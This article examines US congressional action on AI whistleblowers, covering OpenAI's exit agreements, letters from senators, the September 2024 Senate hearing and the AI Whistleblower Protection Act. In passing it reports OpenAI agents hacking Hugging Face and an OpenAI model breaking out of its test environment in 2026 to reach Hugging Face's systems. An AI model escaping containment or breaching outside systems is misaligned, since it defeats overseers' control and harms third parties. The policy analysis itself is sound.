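# The US Congress and AI whistleblowers: the letters to OpenAI, the 2024 Senate hearing and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

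## OpenAI's exit agreements and the letters from Congress in 2024

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. US law forbids employers to punish workers for some of these reports, which are called protected disclosures. These protections are set industry by industry, and in 2024 no federal statute dealt specifically with companies that build artificial intelligence. Congress took notice of the gap that year after journalists found that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had tied departing employees' equity to a promise never to criticise it. Members of both parties wrote to the company. A Senate subcommittee heard testimony from four industry insiders in September, and in May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Its supporters argue that people who see dangers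 inside AI companies need legal protection and cannot rely on company policies alone.

### How the exit agreements worked

Technology companies commonly have their staff sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal confidential information. OpenAI's exit papers added a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a worker to criticise the company, even with public facts. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox saw the papers and described them in May 2024. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it.

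Departing OpenAI employees were under pressure to sign because they risked losing their vested equity, meaning company shares or similar rights they had already earned, if they refused. Those who signed and later criticised the company ran the same risk. People who leave a company normally forfeit only equity that has not yet vested. The secrecy clause made the arrangement hard to detect from outside. A former employee who had signed could not explain his silence, so nobody else could tell whether he had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

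Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned two years later without signing the exit agreement. TIME put the equity at stake at about $2 million. Replying to a post by simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still applied.

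Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days. He said that the company had never used the provision and that he had been unaware of it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Vox then published leaked documents. According to Gizmodo's summary, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that threatened former employees with the loss of their equity, though Altman could have signed without reading the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices and his involvement in them. Markov made the accusation in a declaration to a federal court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

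The threat to cancel equity could pressure employees to sign even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they had no way of knowing at the time that it wouldn't.

### What US law protected in 2024

No single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of separate statutes for railway workers, food workers and people who file workplace-safety complaints. The most relevant federal laws for an OpenAI employee concerned securities. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. Both forbid retaliation, which includes dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting and other harm to a worker because of a protected disclosure. Sarbanes-Oxley applies mainly to publicly traded companies,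 and OpenAI was not publicly traded.

Dodd-Frank also created rewards for people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices US financial markets. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, count more than $2.2 billion in awards since the programme began in 2012. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) bars companies from impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, and Whistleblower Network News notes that the SEC's rules apply to privately held companies. This rule was the strongest federal tool available against OpenAI's contracts, but it covers only securities violations. An employee who feared that a model could help someone make a weapon would have had to frame that concern as a report that the company had misled its investors.

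Federal employees had protections closer to what AI workers wanted. According to *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), the Congressional Research Service's legal overview for members of Congress, a covered worker may disclose information that the worker reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger need not be illegal, and the worker need not be right, as long as the belief was reasonable. The 1989 Act covers most of the federal civil service but does not cover employees of private companies.

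State law varied. California, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, protects private employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. It does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* points out that New York protects such reports if the risk to public health or safety is serious and specific. Courts in many states also let workers sue when an employer fires them for a reason that violates clear public policy, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that even a lawyer may struggle to predict whether a given report would qualify.

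Bullock and Arnold illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case. A company's routine safety test shows that its new model, with some prompting to get around its safeguards, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to evade, and it misrepresents the test results in public. An employee reports the true results in confidence to a government agency, and the company fires her. It is doubtful that she has any recourse, because the company may not have broken any law. Her position would be worse if the company had simply kept quiet about the results, since the false public statements might themselves be unlawful.

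Such an employee faced two further obstacles. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret to the government in confidence, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A broad non-disclosure agreement can deter a worker even where a court would refuse to enforce it, because she cannot be sure of that in advance and may have to pay for a lawsuit to find out. Congress had already protected workers who report lawful dangers in at least one private industry. Bullock and Arnold point to railway workers, whom federal law protects when they report hazardous safety or security conditions.

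### From the open letter to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo signed, as did William Saunders, who described the exit agreement to the Senate that September. The signers argued that confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

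They addressed their demands to the companies and did not ask for legislation. They wanted an end to non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risks, an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture that tolerates open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed. Even so, this request went further than the statutes described above, none of which was written to protect people who publish a company's secrets about dangers that break no law.

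Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, said that his law firm had filed a formal complaint with the SEC on behalf of one or more whistleblowers, and had then sent a letter to the agency's chairman, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had received the letter from whistleblowers, and his office gave a copy to the Associated Press.

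Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC;
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- confidentiality terms covering agreements that themselves contained securities violations;
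- a waiver of the payments that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The consent requirement is arguably the most serious of these, because an employee who asks the company for permission to report it reveals that she plans to. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and have it notify all past and current employees of their right to report. They also argued that changing the agreements afterward should not rule out enforcement. In 2015 the SEC had sanctioned the contractor KBR over similar wording, even though KBR had agreed to correct it.

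### Three letters to Sam Altman

Members of Congress sent Altman three letters in little more than two weeks. One was from five senators (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024), one was from Grassley alone (Grassley, 2024), and one was from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024).

| Date | Signers | Main subject | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|
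| 22 July | Schatz, Luján, Welch and Warner (Democrats), King (independent) | Safety and security commitments | 13 August |
| 1 August | Grassley (Republican) | Freedom to report to federal authorities | 15 August |
| 8 August | Warren and Trahan (Democrats) | Whistleblower protections and Altman's conflicts of interest | 22 August |

Most of the five senators' twelve questions concerned safety testing and cybersecurity, such as whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Four questions dealt with employees. The senators asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to commit to removing any other term that could punish public criticism, such as a power to exclude employees from "tender offers", organised sales in which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash. A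 company that controls who may sell can hurt a critic without cancelling any shares, so a promise never to claw back vested equity would not have been enough. The senators also asked what procedures employees had for raising concerns. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether it followed the same rules itself.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He pledged that the company would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless the agreement was mutual, NDTV reported. Kwon also described an employee handbook that prohibited retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency, and an anonymous "Integrity Line". OpenAI had opened the line in March 2024, two months before the Vox report. Kohn had already told the Washington Post that the senators'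 requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on staff, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

Grassley's letter was shorter and narrower. He was then the ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee, that is, its senior member from the minority party, and in that position he could ask for records but could not compel OpenAI to produce them. His staff had spoken with OpenAI's on 19 July and again on 29 July and had requested documents both times. He now put three questions:

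1. Had OpenAI changed its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements to remove the restrictive provisions? If so, he wanted copies.
2. How many requests had it received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it allowed each disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had it faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

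The question about requests for consent was the shrewdest. If OpenAI's contracts had required employees to ask for consent, the company should have had records of who asked and how it answered. Even a count of zero would have been informative, because it could have meant that employees were afraid to ask.

OpenAI responded in the press the same day. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, and that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May and had since updated its documents, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Press Herald. Altman added on X that the company had also voided the provisions allowing it to cancel vested equity. Grassley wanted documents as proof, and his spokesperson said that OpenAI had not yet provided the ones his staff had requested. He had good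 reason to insist, because non-disparagement was only one of the four violations alleged to the SEC. Neither statement mentioned another of them, the waiver of whistleblower awards, so he needed the text of the new agreements to check whether OpenAI had removed that clause.

After reading Kwon's reply, Warren and Trahan asked for evidence of each of its claims. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who made one. They requested every version of the handbook since January 2022 and the notices OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July 2024. They also asked which document governs if the handbook and an employment agreement conflict. If the agreement prevails, a handbook that permits reports to government gives little protection to someone whose signed contract forbids them. The rest of the letter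 dealt with safety reviews and Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI.

The two Democrats were also the most open about possible legislation. They asked whether Congress needed to intervene to protect people who warn of harms from AI, and they listed three whistleblower bills they had introduced before. Their letter wrongly attributes to the June open letter a statement that its signers had "lost confidence" in OpenAI.

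### What became of the requests

Neither a reply from OpenAI to Grassley nor a later letter from him to the company appears to be public. In April 2025 Grassley, by then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, mentioned his letter to OpenAI when he accused Meta of trying to silence the whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley mentioned the letter again that June, in a press release about support for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The outcome of the SEC complaint does not appear to be public, but the SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a public outcome is weak evidence that it did nothing.

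Later letters from Congress to OpenAI have mostly concerned other subjects. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for records of the audit committee that reviews conflicts of interest. Warren and Trahan had asked about that committee's investigations 21 months earlier. Senator Richard Blumenthal sought records about OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*). OpenAI answered Representative Greg Casar's questions about cybersecurity incidents that summer, but Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient because OpenAI had described what happened without releasing the logs he had asked for.

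## The Senate hearing of September 2024

On 17 September 2024, less than six weeks after Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman, four people with inside experience of large technology companies testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists the witnesses as Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, William Saunders and David Evan Harris. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress, according to the two senators' announcement, distributed by Public (2024).

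Altman had testified at the first of the six hearings, in May 2023, and Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) shows that both senators had him in mind. Blumenthal recalled Altman sitting in his office and assuring him that safeguards would prevent the technology's dangers. Hawley said that the executives who had made rosy predictions to the subcommittee always seemed to have a large financial interest in them. He said the new witnesses would let the senators start to test those promises.

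Most of the hearing was not about whistleblowers. The witnesses discussed how soon AI might match human intelligence. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about faked videos of election candidates, and Senator John Kennedy pressed Harris on what licensing AI developers would achieve and why existing liability law was not enough. Blumenthal and Hawley were drafting a framework that would license companies doing high-risk AI work, create an independent oversight body and make companies liable for harm, but Blumenthal's summary of it did not mention whistleblowers. The subject came up in three of the four opening statements and in one exchange during Blumenthal's second round of questions. Even so, *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written for Princeton CITP by an attendee, identifies whistleblower protection as one of three recommendations that the witnesses made repeatedly. The attendee had worked on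 the issue before and may have been listening for it.

### What the witnesses had seen

Toner served on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. Toner (2024) wrote in her *Written testimony* that the experience taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she meant, she described a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate the release of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products. In the safety board's early days, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. She also mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event that OpenAI feared would upstage it. People inside OpenAI later raised concerns that the company had not fully carried out its safety commitments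 before the launch.

Journalists had already reported both incidents, and the second happened after Toner had left the board. She told Hawley that her confidentiality obligations limited what she could say. Her testimony therefore added a former director's backing to the existing reports but few new facts. The breach in India was Microsoft's, but it supports her argument about internal guardrails because the companies had created the safety board themselves and Microsoft could go ahead without it.

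Saunders spent three years at OpenAI working on alignment, the study of how people can understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. Saunders (2024) wrote in his *Written Testimony* that, for long periods, security gaps would have allowed him "or hundreds of other engineers at the company" to bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour when testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control systems that could outwit their supervisors, no longer existed. Its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

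Later in the hearing, Saunders explained how this happened in practice. He said the company would tell customers that a product would ship by a certain date and only then decide how much safety work to do, subject to office politics. It was also reluctant, he said, to adopt security measures that slowed its researchers, because "research velocity" was one of its goals. Toner had described a similar pattern in her written testimony, without naming a company. She wrote that launch dates at some firms determined how much safety work could fit in beforehand, and asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

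Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and founded a team there called Ethical AI. Promotions and raises depended on launching things, so she and her colleagues turned ethical practice into something they could launch: "model cards", which state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. But the incentive remained. As Mitchell (2024) wrote in her *Written Testimony*, "You're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". At the hearing she said that tech companies find it useful to have ethics and safety teams they can tell senators about, but usually leave those teams out of critical decisions. By her account, people who work on safety also rise more slowly, so fewer of them reach positions where they could change how a company works. If she is right, the employees most likely to notice a danger often have little power to correct it from inside.

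Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023, on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams. Neither team existed by the time he testified. He called voluntary self-regulation "a myth" and argued that when one company acts responsibly, a less responsible one fills the gap. His example came from his first year, when Facebook decided to show people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok won the audience for viral videos, and by the time of the hearing Facebook and Instagram were trying to win it back with Reels, which are essentially the same kind of video.

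Harris drew a related lesson from California, where he had helped write two bills on election deepfakes. Industry lobbyists would ask legislators late in the process to replace "shall" with "may", which turns a duty into an option. By that standard, OpenAI's promises to the senators that summer were all optional. Harris's testimony was mostly about social media and elections, though, and he was the only witness at the hearing who did not bring up whistleblower protection.

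### The exchange on whistleblowers

Blumenthal noted that several witnesses had mentioned the need to protect whistleblowers and invited anyone who wished to say more. Saunders began with the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, which he said had made him aware of the legal position of people who want to talk about problems at a company. He then asked for two things, which he had summed up in his written testimony as "a clear point of contact, and legal protections for whistleblowing employees".

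The contact mattered because employees did not know which part of the government understood a particular kind of problem, and they wanted to reach someone with the right expertise and some ability to act. Saunders said legal protection should apply when an employee suspects a harm or risk to society, as well as a violation of law. He had signed the June open letter, which addressed its demands to the companies, and was now asking Congress to legislate.

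Mitchell described the difficulty of deciding whether to speak out. She had taught herself the difference between blowing the whistle and breaking a non-disclosure agreement, because nobody at work had explained it. Ideally, she said, an employee could call an agency with a hypothetical question before taking any risk. As things stood, "it's you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", with lawyers ready to exploit the smallest wrong move. The employee might lose her job and then be unable to pay a lawyer to fight the dismissal. Mitchell suggested requiring companies to explain whistleblowing during orientation, and said their leaders should make clear that they support it.

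An advice line and an orientation session would cost little and would not require a new definition of what counts as a danger. Mitchell's written testimony raised a harder problem. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A company can therefore retaliate and claim that it dismissed the worker for something else. Mitchell wrote that, as far as she could understand, this made existing whistleblower protections "virtually meaningless". She is a computer scientist, and her claim is too sweeping as a statement of law, since workers do sometimes prove retaliation. But the difficulty of proving it limits what Saunders's request could achieve, because a law that protects more kinds of report would still help only employees who can show that they were dismissed for reporting.

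Toner said the gap was particularly wide in AI because so few rules applied to technology companies. Many of the practices that worried their employees were therefore legal, and it was very unclear whether existing whistleblower protections applied. An employee would have to guess whether her concern was enough of a financial issue for the SEC to cover her. Toner concluded that the need for whistleblower protections "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". The transcript in Whistleblower Network News's *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) has the same wording.

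Blumenthal called this a very important point and restated it in legal terms. He said a company's failure to develop safety and control features might not be illegal, so whistleblower laws, read strictly, might not protect an employee who reported it, even if the practice was unethical and harmful. He did not propose a bill in response. He then asked whether companies' pay and promotions rewarded safety.

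Congress could close the gap that Toner described by setting safety rules for AI, so that an employee who reported a breach would be reporting something illegal, or by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not a rule exists. Toner wanted Congress to do both, and her written testimony recommended whistleblower protection alongside transparency requirements, independent audits and clearer liability. Legislators could protect reports of danger without first agreeing on how a company should test a model, but an employee would then have to judge for herself whether a danger was serious enough. Mitchell wanted to remove that sort of uncertainty.

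It also leaves open what happens after the report. If the practice is legal, the official who receives the report may have no power to stop it, and Saunders had asked for a contact who could act. The Princeton CITP attendee's partial answer was that employees' reports show regulators company conduct they would not otherwise see, and that regulators need this information to develop effective rules. On that view, protection is most useful while regulation lags behind the technology, because the reports can show legislators which practices to regulate.

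### How much weight the testimony can bear

All four witnesses were critics who, according to Blumenthal, had left AI companies over concerns about the companies' commitment to safety. No one represented OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta. Mitchell was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models made by others, but she appeared in a personal capacity. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM and NVIDIA had testified at earlier hearings in the series, before Saunders made his statements about security, so their testimony could not have addressed them.

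One exchange suggests what a company's reply might have added. Harris criticised Hugging Face for continuing to host versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose training data included thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Mitchell said that she had not known this and that it was a serious concern. She added that companies were in a difficult position, because she believed that searching for such images could itself be illegal. Her answer gave the senators a possible reason for inaction other than indifference, though it did not refute Harris's criticism.

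Saunders's statement about GPT-4 was the most serious factual allegation at the hearing. He made it under oath and from direct experience, but nobody else there confirmed it, and it concerned a period that had ended by February 2024. Mitchell and Harris knew their companies just as well, but much of what they described predated the race to release chatbots.

Toner answered Hawley's questions cautiously. He read her a passage from Altman's 2023 testimony, in which Altman said that OpenAI tests every new system extensively before release, brings in external experts and puts robust monitoring in place. Hawley asked whether that was accurate. Toner replied that the company's activities could accurately be characterised that way, but she was concerned about who decided how much testing was enough, and under what incentives. She said a safety team might help shape a product from the beginning,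 or might receive it a couple of weeks before the deadline with instructions to make it as good as possible. She added that she was speaking about the industry and did not have specific incidents at OpenAI in mind. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research advanced, and that she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions were right.

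This weakens any suggestion that Altman had lied to the subcommittee about testing. It also strengthens the case for a whistleblower law that covers danger as well as illegality, because an employee who believes the testing was far too limited has nothing unlawful to report if the company described it accurately and broke no rule.

None of the four witnesses described an employee who had suffered retaliation for reporting a danger to the government. They described deterrents to reporting, such as the threat of losing equity, the lack of advice and the cost of a lawsuit. The absence of retaliation cases might mean that companies rarely punish such reports, or that employees are deterred from making them.

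Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined all six of the subcommittee's hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, and identified three ideas that participants shared: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies advance the nation's values and interests by building it. Industry witnesses put forward these ideas and senators adopted them, sometimes without the original qualifications. For example, Altman said at the first hearing that current systems could not yet cure cancer, and at the second Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the productive uses of AI. Leach argues that such beliefs made strong regulation seem infeasible or even un-American.

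Her claim that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is overstated. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her own table lists 21 witnesses and assigns eleven of them, about half, wholly or partly to the industry. The eleven include Mitchell and two professors.

Leach quotes only remarks from the earlier hearings, and the insiders departed from the pattern in some respects. NVIDIA's chief scientist had told the subcommittee that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Harris said that the horses had not left the barn. Toner called competition with China "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". On other points they sounded much like the executives. Toner said that AI could raise living standards and help solve global problems, and Saunders warned that if human-level AI did not arrive in three years, it would arrive in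 five or ten.

Whistleblower protection is compatible with all three beliefs that Leach describes. A senator who thinks AI is beneficial, unstoppable and vital to the country can still want to hear from an engineer who knows that hundreds of people could steal the model. Licensing is harder to reconcile with those beliefs, because it would let the government decide who may build the technology. This difference may partly explain why a whistleblower bill could attract sponsors from both parties.

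## What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with five other senators: the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Schatz had led the five senators' letter to Altman, and Hawley and Klobuchar had questioned the witnesses at the September 2024 hearing. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, which deals with employment law and which Grassley does not chair.

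The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), H.R. 3460, was introduced on the same day. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as its sponsor, with seven cosponsors: the Republican John Moolenaar and six Democrats, including Ted Lieu. According to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), six advocacy groups endorsed the legislation, including the National Whistleblower Center, whose chairman, Stephen Kohn, had brought the complaint about OpenAI to the SEC.

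### Who may report what, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for their work, so it covers many people outside AI developers. For example, a loan officer could use it if she found that her bank's lending software broke federal discrimination law. The bill's definitions exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. This exception becomes harder to apply as companies build advanced models into office software.

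Workers may report an AI security vulnerability, meaning a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. They may also report an AI violation, which means any breach of federal law connected with AI, or any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill takes the danger test from the law for federal employees and adds the words about a failure to respond.

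A worker who turns out to be wrong is still protected if her belief was reasonable. The bill's wording is stricter than the good-faith requirement Luskin describes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, since a person can sincerely believe something that no reasonable colleague would.

The bill protects a worker who reports to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. She may also report within the company to her supervisor, or to anyone else working for the employer who she reasonably believes has authority to investigate the problem or act on it. The bill also protects her if she testifies or helps in an official investigation. The open letter of June 2024 had proposed regulators, board members and outside experts as recipients. The bill covers regulators but not outside experts, and it covers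 board members only if a court accepts that a director "works for" the company.

An employer may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against the worker because of such a report. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment", which matters at companies whose former staff still hold shares they cannot easily sell.

### From the Labor Department to a jury

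A worker who suffers retaliation would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor. The department would handle the complaint under a procedure that Congress created in 2000 for airline workers. The worker would have to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in what the employer did, though not necessarily the main one. The employer could then avoid liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

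*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) rates this burden of proof as best practice. The paper is a clause-by-clause critique for two nonprofits that support the bill. The burden of proof partly addresses Mitchell's complaint that employers can dismiss people at will and give some other reason, because the employer would have to prove that reason.

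Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe such a dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her objections counted as protected disclosures, the short interval would help her show that they contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues want to go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, as California law does, though the employer could still rebut the presumption.

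The bill itself sets no deadline for complaints to the department. But it applies the rules and procedures of the aviation statute, which gives workers 90 days from the retaliation, so the same limit almost certainly applies. This is a short time for someone who has just lost her job and needs a lawyer. Gitau and colleagues list only the much longer time limits for going to court.

If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, she may sue in federal district court. Either side can request a jury trial. The bill bars a suit filed more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the material facts. She may not sue after ten years in any case.

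Read literally, the bill bars a claim once either the six-year or the three-year limit has passed. Nobody could then sue after the sixth year, so the ten-year limit would have no purpose. Gitau and colleagues therefore read the bill as allowing whichever period ends later, which is probably what the drafters intended. If a company dismisses a worker on 1 March 2027 and she discovers on 1 June 2031 that her report was the reason, the literal reading gives her until March 2033 to sue, and the more generous one gives her until June 2034.

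She may still be too late, because she must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and her 90 days to complain would have ended in May 2027. Unless the department excused late complaints, the long time limits would mainly help people who complained on time and then waited years for a decision.

A worker who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Suppose that such an engineer spends a year out of work and that equity made up half of her pay:

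| | Lost pay | Double back pay, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| Counting salary and equity | $557,000 | $1,114,000 |
| Counting salary alone | $278,500 | $557,000 |

If equity makes up half of a worker's pay and a court leaves it out, doubling her back pay gives her only what she would have earned by staying. The company would then pay nothing extra for retaliating, apart from interest, legal costs and other damages. The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows workers to recover lost equity, but they note that courts often treat such losses as speculative and that a California court has held that stock options are not wages.

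Finally, the bill would prevent contracts from waiving the rights it creates and employers from forcing workers into arbitration before they seek relief. An exit agreement like OpenAI's, for example, could not take away a worker's protection for reporting a danger to a regulator.

### Three invented reports

An engineer might find that several hundred colleagues could copy her company's newest model unnoticed, much as Saunders said he could have stolen GPT-4. She might tell the head of security, who does nothing, and then the FBI. If the company fired her for this, the bill would clearly protect her. She would not have to show that anyone stole the model, that the company broke a law, or that the model is dangerous.

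Her position would be weaker if the hole exposed only an older model, because the definition covers AI at or near the state of the art when the lapse occurs. The definition also concerns people who might acquire a model, so it fits badly when the model itself breaks into a system. Sayidali and colleagues discuss the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen that escape would probably have had to report it as a substantial and specific danger.

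In the second, harder case, a researcher has planned three weeks of tests to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her managers cut the tests to four days to meet a launch date, and she complains to her supervisor and to a member of Congress. If no federal law requires the tests and the company has not lied about them, she has to rely on the danger test. She has a good case if the model had already given alarming answers and the company ignored them. Her case is weaker if four days of testing turned up nothing, because she can say only that longer tests might have found something.

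Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, and a company could describe an employee's report as one of those. Employees have less evidence of specific dangers when their company does less testing, so the bill would protect them least at the companies that test most carelessly.

Luskin would solve this by also protecting people who report that a company has broken its own safety protocols, and gives OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o as an example. That would protect the researcher if her company had promised in writing to run three weeks of tests, but it might also encourage companies to promise less.

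Gitau and colleagues object to the requirement that the company have failed to respond appropriately to the danger. No other federal whistleblower law contains it, they write, and courts might need years to work out what it means. In the meantime, an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the worker had no protection. They would delete the requirement.

They overstate one part of the problem when they say that she would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response. The reasonable belief standard applies to both, so she would need good grounds for thinking the response inadequate, not proof. But the phrase also creates a problem for someone who tells her supervisor about a danger on the day she discovers it. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so on a strict reading there is no failure for her to report, and the bill might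 not protect this first warning even if it would protect a second.

In the third case, the researcher takes her warning to a newspaper, and the bill does not protect her. Bullock and Arnold accept this restriction because companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets, and a broader law might let a disgruntled employee give those secrets to a competitor. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when earlier reports have failed, official channels would be futile, or the danger is serious and imminent. They concede that US law has no precedent for this.

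A worker's concerns could still reach the public indirectly. The bill protects a worker who tells any member of Congress, and the member may decide to publicise what the worker says. Grassley's office did something similar in 2024, when it gave the press the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC. The worker would have no control over whether or when a member did this.

### Equity withheld from someone who has reported nothing

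The dispute that drew Congress's attention to OpenAI began when Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, expecting to lose his vested equity as a result. The bill would probably not help someone in that position. It forbids employers to punish workers for making a protected disclosure, and someone who has only refused to sign a contract has not made one.

The outcome could be different if she had earlier warned her supervisor about a danger and could show that the warning contributed to the company's decision about her shares. The ban covers discrimination after employment ends, so it could plausibly apply to cancelled equity or exclusion from a share sale.

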